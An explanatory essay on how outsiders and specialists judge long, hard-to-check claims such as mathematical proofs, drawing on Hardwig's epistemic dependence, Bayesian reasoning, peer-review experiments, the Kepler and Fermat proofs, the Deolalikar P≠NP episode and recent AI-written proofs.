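# How to judge a highly complex claim when few experts can check it

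## Why do complex claims go unchecked?

A highly complex claim rests on something too long or too specialised for most people to check, such as a proof of several hundred pages or a program of several million lines. Usually a few people could check it. Suppose a mathematician posts a long proof of a famous conjecture. Perhaps a dozen people have the background to read it, but each would need months and has other work to do. Meanwhile, other mathematicians want to know whether they can build on the result, and a journal has to decide whether to publish it. Nearly everyone who forms a view of the proof will not have read it.

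In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure". Roughly, this means that one can label each small patch of the sphere with triples of complex numbers so that the labels on neighbouring patches fit together smoothly. Heinz Hopf had asked in 1947 which spheres have such a structure, and this was the only case still open. Alpöge posted a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written with the company's model, Claude. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI in Quanta, quoted the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed. Another geometer, Phillip Engel, did the necessary computations himself, was convinced and wrote a clearer account. An influential 1996 paper had asserted the opposite, and mathematicians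 now think it is wrong, which is awkward for anyone who trusts the literature.

### Relying on other people's evidence

Philosophers use John Hardwig's term *epistemic dependence* for having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. Everyone except the few experts who can check a complex claim is in this position. Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believed without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He had reasons to think that other people had the evidence. In his formula, B "has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe" the claim. B may be unable to repeat A's inquiry, judge it, or even follow it. Hardwig admitted that he could not read the books that supported his own belief in relativity. Someone in B's position is an outsider to the claim, and a specialist from a neighbouring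 field is often an outsider too.

Even experts often rely on evidence they have not checked themselves. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five groups, went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and ended up with 47 of the kind they wanted. Hardwig wrote that many authors of such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Later collaborations have grown much larger. According to Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated*, a paper from the laboratory CERN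 on the mass of the Higgs boson used 24 of its 33 pages to list authors and their affiliations.

Hardwig illustrated the pattern with five people. A has established *m*, and B has established *n*. C takes *m* from A and works out that *m* implies *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and works out that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E hears *p* from D. If this is the only route to *p*, nobody holds all the evidence for it. Hardwig thought it absurd to conclude that *p* is unknown, since most of science would then be unknown as well. He concluded that either E knows *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it.

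In 1985 Hardwig left the choice to the reader. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he defended vicarious knowledge, as Miller and Freiman recount in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. He argued that research teams depend on trust, which he called "blind", according to *Contextual Trust* (2023). Researchers have to trust a colleague to be both knowledgeable and truthful. Hardwig doubted that fear of punishment could secure truthfulness, because institutions often have no effective sanctions against fraud.

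Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman objected to calling such trust "blind", because people usually have plenty of indirect evidence. They hear the same report from several sources, know something about an informant's sincerity and competence, and can see how often an expert's predictions come true. Boaz Miller defended Hardwig by comparing two scientists who each trust a colleague and have exactly the same evidence of that colleague's reliability. One colleague has good data and the other has defective data. Only the scientist who trusts the first colleague ends up with knowledge, so the difference must lie in what the colleague has.

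The dispute over the word "knowledge" probably matters little to someone who has to judge a proof, since both sides agree that the outsider's evidence is about people. Miller's comparison does matter in practice, because good and bad expert work can look the same from outside. Anyone who accepted the 1996 paper on the six-dimensional sphere had much the same reasons as someone who accepts a correct paper.

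Even in mathematics, few people check complex claims for themselves. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) observes that a reader can in principle work through every step of every proof, whereas repeating an experiment can take substantial resources. But Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills over 100 printed pages, and *Passages of Proof* puts the number of people who can claim to understand it at "only a handful". Everyone else says the theorem is proved because they believe the experts. They did not take Fermat's own word for it. His note of about 1637 announced a "truly marvelous proof" that the margin was too small to hold. Longworth (2015), in *In the Margins*, takes this note as the most famous example of mathematical testimony. Hardwig's account explains why people trusted the experts but not Fermat. A chain of trust is sound only if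 it ends with someone who has the evidence, and no one else ever saw any evidence for Fermat's claim.

### Four questions about one claim

People who ask whether a proof "is right" may be asking whether its conclusion is true, whether every step follows, whether it proves the conclusion as stated or only something similar, or whether anyone understands why it works.

An invalid argument can reach a true conclusion, even in school arithmetic. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, because striking out the 3s in 13/39 leaves 1/9, and the correct value is 1/3. So a critic who finds a *gap* in a proof, meaning a step that does not follow as written, has found a flaw in the argument. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the step.

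A valid argument can also prove something other than the claim it was meant to support. The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and a computer checks the submitted proofs. At the start of December 2026, news reports put the number of solved problems at 2,616. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a sceptical blog post, reports that many of the proofs the computer accepted were valid but answered the wrong mathematical question, so the original problems were still open.

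Understanding is distinct from the other three, and some mathematicians think it is the most important. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with the geometer Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Understanding also helps mathematicians build on a result in ways that knowing only that it is correct does not. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions, some of them partial, to 372 open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in those papers could do many further things with them.

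Mathematicians can become confident in a claim while they are still working to understand a proof of it, as with the claim about the six-dimensional sphere. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the statement in a form that a computer can check. Abouzaid said that this was making mathematicians confident of the statement, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's own proof and connecting it with the formal one had "just begun".

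### Why so few people check

A thorough check takes months, and most of the people who could do it would otherwise be proving theorems of their own. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that nobody pays them to check.

Checking a complex claim also earns little credit. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, discussed a claimed proof whose four main papers ran to about 500 pages and relied on thousands more. In her view, the author has the duty to convince others, but anyone else who rewrote the proof in normal language should get as much credit as the author. She could imagine no other incentive to take on so large a task. Mathematicians do not usually share credit this way. Bessis, who had already left academia to found a startup, once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a young mathematician would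 write out the proof. He later realized that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". There is a similar problem with "folk theorems", which a whole field accepts although nobody can point to a published proof. Referees may reject a paper that supplies the missing proof because they consider it unoriginal.

A careful check of a theorem is what economists would call a public good. Everyone who relies on the theorem benefits, but the checker does all the work, so each qualified reader has a reason to wait for someone else to start.

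Complex claims also go unchecked because few readers have the necessary background. O'Neil complained that the abc manuscripts were full of objects "that nobody has ever heard of". When an author has built a private theory over many years, the people who know it best are likely to be former students and close colleagues. They can check it fastest, but they are also the most likely to share the author's blind spots. Two checkers' verdicts are *independent* to the extent that one checker would not simply repeat the other's mistake, and independence is hard to get from a small circle.

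A shortage of qualified people can hold up even a short check. Kallel and El Louadi compared two OpenAI results from 2026. In May a model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and on the day of the announcement five mathematicians posted a short version of the disproof that they had verified themselves. In August the company published ten more results with computer-checked proofs, including a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns objects called von Neumann algebras. A human still had to read the statement of that result, 223 lines of code, which would take the right reader an afternoon. But those lines relied on 22 definitions written specially for it. The right reader would have to be a specialist in von Neumann algebras who is also fluent in the programming language and willing to spend days on another organisation's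 claim. Four weeks later Kallel and El Louadi could find no such person who had publicly checked the statement. These two cases suggest that too few people were available to do the check, but two cases from one company prove little in general.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use a simple model of the problem. If a claim costs *g* to produce, claims appear at a rate of budget divided by *g*. If a competent reading takes *a* hours and a field has *H* expert hours available, the field can judge *H*/*a* claims in the same period. AI is lowering *g* (the August results cost less than $2,000 per problem), while *H* hardly changes over a few years. The October release alone contained 722 manuscripts, which would take a single reader sixty years at one month each. DeMillo and Lipton call this "industrial pollution" and expect the supply of human attention to fall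 behind.

That forecast seems too gloomy in one respect, because AI is also making errors cheaper to find.

### Starting odds and new evidence

Someone who cannot check a claim can still consider its *base rate*, the share of comparable past claims that turned out to be correct. A study by the AI evaluation project MathArena gives a rough figure for ordinary mathematics. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich summarised the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The researchers had an AI model extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where authors post work before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. The model reported a major error in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months.

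Gehrunger thinks the drop probably happened because authors had begun to run such checks themselves before posting. He also allows that a model may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that AI helped to write, in which case the later papers only look better. The method detects false theorems by finding counterexamples, so the 6% leaves out any paper whose theorem is true but whose proof is broken.

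Early error counts can also mislead. Four days after OpenAI's October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Readers had barely started checking the proofs by then, so three withdrawals was a minimum.

A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about the particular claim should move it. How far depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

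new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a specialist who spends a week on a paper would find nothing wrong with 90% of papers whose main claim is true and 30% of those whose main claim is false. A report of no errors then has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. For an ordinary paper, a base rate of 94% means prior odds of about 16 to 1, and the report raises them to about 48 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the paper is instead a stranger's solution to a famous problem, and we assume that one in a hundred such solutions has held up, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The same report raises them to 3 to 99, so the claim is still only about 3% likely to be true.

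All of these inputs except the 94% are invented, and in real cases the hard part is deciding which past claims are comparable. A claim to have solved a famous problem has a different starting point depending on whether it comes from a stranger, a leading specialist or an AI system that has solved others before.

If a second specialist read the stranger's paper separately and also found no error, the odds would triple again to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A second specialist who has only talked to the first adds nothing, because that report would be the same whether the claim is true or false. Hardwig refused to count an expert's word as evidence for the claim itself, while the odds form does count it. But the calculation is consistent with his view that B's reasons depend on A's, since a hundred people who repeat A add no evidence beyond A's own report.

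### The kinds of check

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read a paper before publication. For the most important long proofs, groups of specialists go through the argument together, sometimes for years. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof once someone has rewritten it in a formal language. A checker who is less capable than the claimant can test randomly chosen parts of a claim, or cross-examine the claimant with a rival's help. When a claim can't be proved, as with most experiments, other teams can repeat the work or reanalyse the data. An outsider who can do none of this can still assess the experts by looking at their track records, their interests and whether they reached their verdicts independently.

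## What does peer review catch?

Peer review is the only formal check that most published claims get. The specialists who read the manuscript, known as referees or reviewers, usually do not fully verify its claims, partly because journals don't ask them to. Readers still tend to treat publication as a sign that someone has done so.

### What journals ask of referees

Editors want to know whether a paper is sound and whether it matters. In mathematics, the traditional questions, which come from J. E. Littlewood, are whether it is new, correct and surprising. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and got 13 replies. The editors rated the importance of a referee's tasks from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.7 for judging novelty, 4.5 for checking correctness and 4.3 for judging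 interest. With so few replies the order means little, but the editors clearly wanted referees to judge more than correctness.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and on 100 technical reports by referees. The most prestigious journals often split the review into two steps. Senior mathematicians first give "quick opinions" on whether the result is important. Someone else, often younger, checks the proofs only if those opinions are favorable. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen contrasts this with "mega-journals" such as PLOS ONE, which ask referees only whether the work is sound.

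Referees of an experimental paper judge whether the methods could support the conclusion. They don't repeat the experiment, but trust the authors to have done what they describe. A referee in mathematics can check the argument itself, except for results it takes from other work, but this takes longer. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the usual time at eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other fields, and some had spent 50 hours on a paper. Because the work is so slow, most mathematics journals ask only one person to referee each paper.

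Acceptance therefore guarantees rather little. The American Mathematical Society asks a referee to be "reasonably convinced" that a paper is accurate. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author primarily responsible for errors, though one editor gave the author 100% of the responsibility and the referee a further 85%. The interviewees also disapproved of authors who submit a doubtful result hoping a referee will find the mistake.

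### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure what reviewers catch is to plant errors in a manuscript and count how many they report. In the 1990s Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), they wanted to see whether reviewers do better when the authors' names are hidden or when reviewers have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference. The 221 reviewers who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

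A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on 607 reviewers who each received three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

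These figures give a rough idea of how much a favourable report should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose a paper either is sound or has exactly one major error, which a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing, as on the first BMJ paper. Even if reviewers never raised false alarms, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.71, or about 1.4, in favour of the paper being sound. It would move a reader from even odds to about 58%. Clean reports from three independent reviewers would have a combined ratio of about 2.8 and move the same reader to about 74%. Real reviewers are less independent. In all three BMJ papers, the error they found most often was the same one, a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments.

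The counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are, though. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list seven more. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, so most reached a sensible verdict on a badly flawed paper. The trial had no error-free version of the paper for comparison, so it is unclear how many would have rejected it without the errors.

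The same trial tested whether training helps. One group attended a workshop, another worked through a self-taught package, and a control group did neither. On the next paper, the trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the control group. They also became harsher, with 92% and 84% recommending rejection. Six months later the benefit had disappeared. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, found ten trials of training, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. This is probably the same BMJ trial, in which case the evidence on whether training improves error detection has hardly grown in two decades.

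Adding an expert reviewer may improve peer review more than training reviewers does. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found little effect from training or checklists. Final papers were better in two trials where editors added a reviewer with statistical expertise, but both trials took place at a single journal.

Reviewers also look harder for errors when they dislike the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave the same methods higher marks in the positive version. A review that finds no errors should therefore reassure an outsider less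 when the study reports a positive result than when it reports no effect.

Some journals never asked reviewers about the things that reviewers miss. In the 1990s Lebeau, Steinmann and Michael surveyed clinical journals and presented the results at the Peer Review Congress. Nearly all the editors (97%) said sound methods mattered in deciding what to publish, but only 33% of their review forms included important criteria for study design, and 42% covered statistics.

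Reviewers do reliably improve the write-up. At the same congress, Purcell and Davidoff compared seven articles in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the original submissions and counted 206 substantive changes. Almost half supplied missing information, often about a study's limitations, and only 7% corrected inaccuracies. The added information helps later readers, who can find a flaw only if the paper describes what the authors did. Missing information is also hard to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions.

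### Two committees judge the same papers

Other experiments measure whether reviewers agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. If the conference had used the other committee, about half of its programme would have been different.

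Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Neither committee knew that a second one existed. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Agreement was lowest on the papers chosen for special presentations. The committees picked 29 and 25, and only three were the same.

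Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 data to find out where the disagreement came from. They modelled each score as a sum:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Here "quality" means only the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share. After adjusting for reviewers' leniency, Cortes and Lawrence found that quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). Their model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' average scores, close to the observed 0.55. Review scores correlated significantly with citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good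 ones.

Most of the disagreement in these experiments, which people often cite as proof that peer review is a lottery, was about merit. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, and in 48% of the answers the reviewers said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Correctness came up less often. The organisers had promised to accept any paper that either committee liked, unless the other found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers for this reason.

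At least four serious errors got past a committee. There may have been many more, because an error that both committees missed would not show up as a disagreement. The 2021 review form asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and those who chose 3, "fairly confident", were also stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent but wrong if both accepted papers according to the number of references.

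### What mathematicians take on trust

Referees should do best in mathematics, since the evidence is in the paper itself. Geist and colleagues asked editors of mathematics journals how much of a paper's proofs a referee ought to check. Of the eleven who answered, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some, though one of the six said he was happy in practice if they checked some. On average, the editors thought 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The estimate was 61% for top journals and 43% for mid-tier ones.

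Most referees do not read line by line. Greiffenhagen's interviewees first look for the outline of the argument and then for the steps where the difficulty must lie. An expert who has worked on a problem knows where earlier attempts failed. One referee said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They skim what seems plausible. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent and "simply believed the second part". Referees also tend to check papers by well-known authors less closely.

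A referee with ten hours to review a paper can sensibly focus on the overall strategy and the steps where errors seem most likely, because checking only that each line follows from the previous one may miss that the whole strategy cannot work. But this leaves errors in places where neither the referee nor the author expects them. Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often they report a gap, and at first neither they nor the author can tell whether it is serious. Usually the author can fill it, but occasionally the two sides never agree, and publication does not settle the matter. For example, a journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture while leading specialists still rejected it.

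Editors may also overrule the person who did the checking. According to Geist and colleagues, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu submitted a theorem about equilibrium in competitive markets to the journal *Econometrica* in 1953, and the mathematician an editor had chosen to check the argument strongly opposed publication. The journal accepted the paper anyway, based on a report a few lines long and comments from an associate editor who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. The weak check did no harm in that case, since economists soon accepted the theorem and it has held up.

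The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson was much more pessimistic. Geist and colleagues quote him as writing, "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He meant that referees glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems all right. Geist and colleagues found one reason to think that peer review still works better in mathematics than in other fields. They compared referees' verdicts using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when referees agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 for four sets of papers from neuroscience and information science. But the referees were judging whether papers were interesting as well as whether they were correct, so the mathematicians may simply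 have had more similar tastes.

Greiffenhagen's editors knew that published papers contain mistakes, but almost all still trusted a published paper more than one that had only appeared online. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Another said, with some exaggeration, that it guarantees at least one person reads each paper. Some journals refuse any submission that depends on an unpublished result.

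Editors also rely on correction after publication. Mathematicians usually find errors when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and the person who finds the error is often the author. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a fatal mistake in his own paper while reading the printer's proofs, after a top journal had accepted it. Someone is more likely to notice a problem in a theorem that many people use, so the important results get the most scrutiny.

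This defence is strongest for short, popular papers. A long proof can become important without many people reading it. Thomas Hales, of the University of Pittsburgh, cited the example of a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren that is fundamental to its field. Hales wondered how he could become confident enough to cite it, and thought he would be very lucky to work through it in a year. Journals also retract few papers, at most a few in every thousand according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that covers research on peer review. Since the planted-error experiments suggest that reviewers miss most major errors, more papers probably deserve retraction.

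### The Kepler conjecture

Hales had more reason than most to think about this, because referees could not fully verify his own best-known proof. In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls can be denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. Such a stack fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. The statement became known as the Kepler conjecture, and some notorious proofs of it were false. Around 1990 the Berkeley mathematician Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed to have a proof, and Hales published counterexamples to his argument. In August 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof.

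The argument starts by dividing space into cells around the balls, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its close neighbours. The next step is to draw the pattern of neighbours as a graph, a set of points joined by lines that do not cross. Hales and Ferguson showed that any counterexample would produce a graph with specific properties, and a computer listed every such graph. For each one, the computer had to show that no real arrangement of balls could match it. The proof also needed many separate inequalities that only a computer could verify.

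The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review "dragged on for years, until the referees became exhausted and quit". They had not found a fatal error. According to Jeffrey Lagarias's description of the review, they checked many individual claims and found them "essentially correct in every case". They were strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not certify the whole proof. The journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Its editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees would examine how the authors had guarded against errors in the computer part but might not check it line by line.

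Hales had already decided to "bypass the referees". In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check in full. More than twenty people took part, and they finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities needs about 5,000 hours of processor time. Such projects no longer need decades of human labour. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

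Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, gives a rare chance to compare the referees' judgment with a complete check. The referees were right that the theorem was true and that the approach worked. But *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports correcting hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the original text, and all twelve referees had missed it. Correction after publication worked here because Hales spent more than a decade on it. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) published a list of errata five years before the formal proof was finished.

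The comparison is also somewhat indirect. Hales rewrote the proof as he went, and in 2007 he adopted a better way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had invented. The computer checked this new proof, and Hales and colleagues noted that nobody had formally verified the one the referees read.

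## How do specialists check a long proof?

Most claimed solutions to famous problems are wrong, so a specialist who opens one usually looks first for a reason to stop reading that can be found quickly, and spends months checking the details only if none turns up. For the Kepler proof, twelve referees spent years verifying details before they gave up.

### Looking for a quick refutation

A good test of a proof is whether the same argument would also prove something false. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent colleagues a paper of about 100 pages claiming that P ≠ NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. A standard NP problem, satisfiability (SAT), is to decide whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables meets a given list of conditions. According to Lipton's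 blog post *A Proof That P Is Not Equal to NP* (2010), Deolalikar argued that if P equalled NP, a theorem of logic would force random SAT problems to have certain structural properties. He then tried to show that they don't.

Readers tried the argument on a similar problem called XORSAT, where a typical condition is that an odd number of three given variables are true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns these conditions into linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly by eliminating one variable at a time. But the solutions of a random XORSAT problem can be scattered in much the same way as those of a hard SAT problem, so if scattered solutions made a problem hard, XORSAT would be hard too. Deolalikar replied, in a response Lipton posted in *Deolalikar Responds to Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, that his argument did not apply to XORSAT because linear equations give its solutions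 a simple description. Several days later, *The P≠NP Proof Is One Week Old* reported that no convincing answer was evident.

Complexity theorists also have "barrier" theorems, which rule out whole families of methods. In 1975, for example, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers that get instant answers to some extra problem. They showed that whether P equals NP on these computers depends on the extra problem. Any argument that claims to settle whether P equals NP, and would work equally well for all such computers, must therefore contain an error, even if nobody has found it.

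Meanwhile, other readers found specific mistakes. Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, wrote to him about two flaws, and Lipton published the letter on 12 August as *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. Urquhart (2010) reports in *P NP buzz* that Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell had already made very similar objections. When several specialists object to the same part of a proof, that is better evidence of a mistake than several general expressions of doubt, although these objections may not have been independent because by then the specialists could all read the same blog.

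The paper became public on 7 August. *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* reports that finding what still seem to be all the major problems took under two weeks. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* describes a dozen or so top researchers dropping their other projects for a week to work in full public view, with no credentials required. Deolalikar restated his claim on 13 August and promised a revision. The blog Computational Complexity (2010) told him to retract until he could address the objections. He had still not done so when Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, reported a clear consensus that the proof was fatally flawed.

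The experts could work this fast because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof. To accept the paper, they would have had to check all of it.

### Reading the hard parts

Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that if a claim survives these tests, specialists look for the step that contains the new idea. Eye-tracking experiments cast some doubt on such descriptions. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. Someone who starts with a quick overview should look at the last line early, but the mathematicians on average first reached it halfway through their reading time. They moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, probably because the mathematicians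 were working out why one line followed from another. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements contradicted this.

How mathematicians read proofs of a few lines is a poor guide to how they read long papers. But Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, found no skimming of research papers either. A referee who has worked on a problem may well go straight to the hard step. Still, mathematicians' own accounts of how they read do not seem very reliable.

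Specialists settle many doubts about a step without proving it. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe a study in which eight mathematicians checked short arguments and were unsure about a step 77 times. They proved the step in only 15 of those cases, sketched how a proof might go in 33, and tried examples in 19, sometimes only a single example. In a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers, 43% agreed that carefully chosen examples often give them enough confidence in a doubtful step to keep reading, and 28% disagreed.

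How strongly an example supports a claim depends on what it tests. The number 1141*n*² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive whole number *n* up to about 10²⁵, but for some larger *n* it is. In an experiment with 97 mathematicians, Weber told one group that a computer had checked the first 10,000 terms of a sequence and found no perfect squares. On average, they rated this 16 out of 100 as evidence that the sequence never contains one. The other group learned that the first 10,000 terms alternately left remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 4, which a perfect square never does, and gave this an average rating of 44. Large perfect squares are rare, so a long run without one is almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The alternating pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

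Mathematicians may disagree about whether the same few lines amount to a proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 of them an argument from undergraduate calculus. It swapped the order of two operations without justifying the swap, which is legitimate in that case but not in general. As Weber and colleagues report, 29 called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then pointed out the missing justification, and 24 of the 29 said this did not make the argument invalid. So most of those who accepted the argument had a different view of what a proof may leave out, and had not overlooked the problem.

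Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on the typical ones, but disagreement about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. The agreement may not extend to long proofs, because a long proof leaves out thousands of steps and its readers can disagree about any of them.

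### Asking the author

The quickest way to find out whether a missing step is routine is to ask the author. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several referees divided up the manuscript. Nick Katz worked on his part through the summer and often emailed Wiles questions, nearly all of which Wiles could answer easily. Then Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Greiffenhagen, quoting Simon Singh's book on the theorem, calls it "a fundamental flaw". Katz had missed the problem when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof. A referee who has to write down what he does not understand is more likely to stop at a bad step than someone listening to a fluent speaker.

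Wiles spent about a year on the repair, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he found a way around the flaw by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 as two papers, and the shorter one, written with Taylor, supplied the missing step.

Most experts believed Wiles's proof before this checking was done. Bill Thurston wrote in an essay that they "quickly came to believe that his proof was basically correct" from its main ideas. The journal received the essay in October 1993, after Katz had found the flaw but before Wiles made it public. The experts were right about the theorem and the strategy, as the Kepler referees were, but the proof did not yet work. In both cases, the main ideas were better evidence that the theorem was true than that the written argument was complete.

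### Lecturing, rewriting and reusing

Thurston thought that this was how mathematics normally works. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) takes the same view and calls a proof "only one step in the direction of confidence". It describes how a mathematician first explains a new proof to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it believable, the mathematician writes it up, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who accept the published version put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Each successful use makes the theorem more believable, because a false theorem is likely to lead to a contradiction eventually. Mathematicians may also prove the theorem in other ways, as they did with quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss alone proved at least six times and which had more than fifty proofs by 1979.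 The paper concludes that formal verification of computer programs would fail, since nobody would want to read or discuss the proofs.

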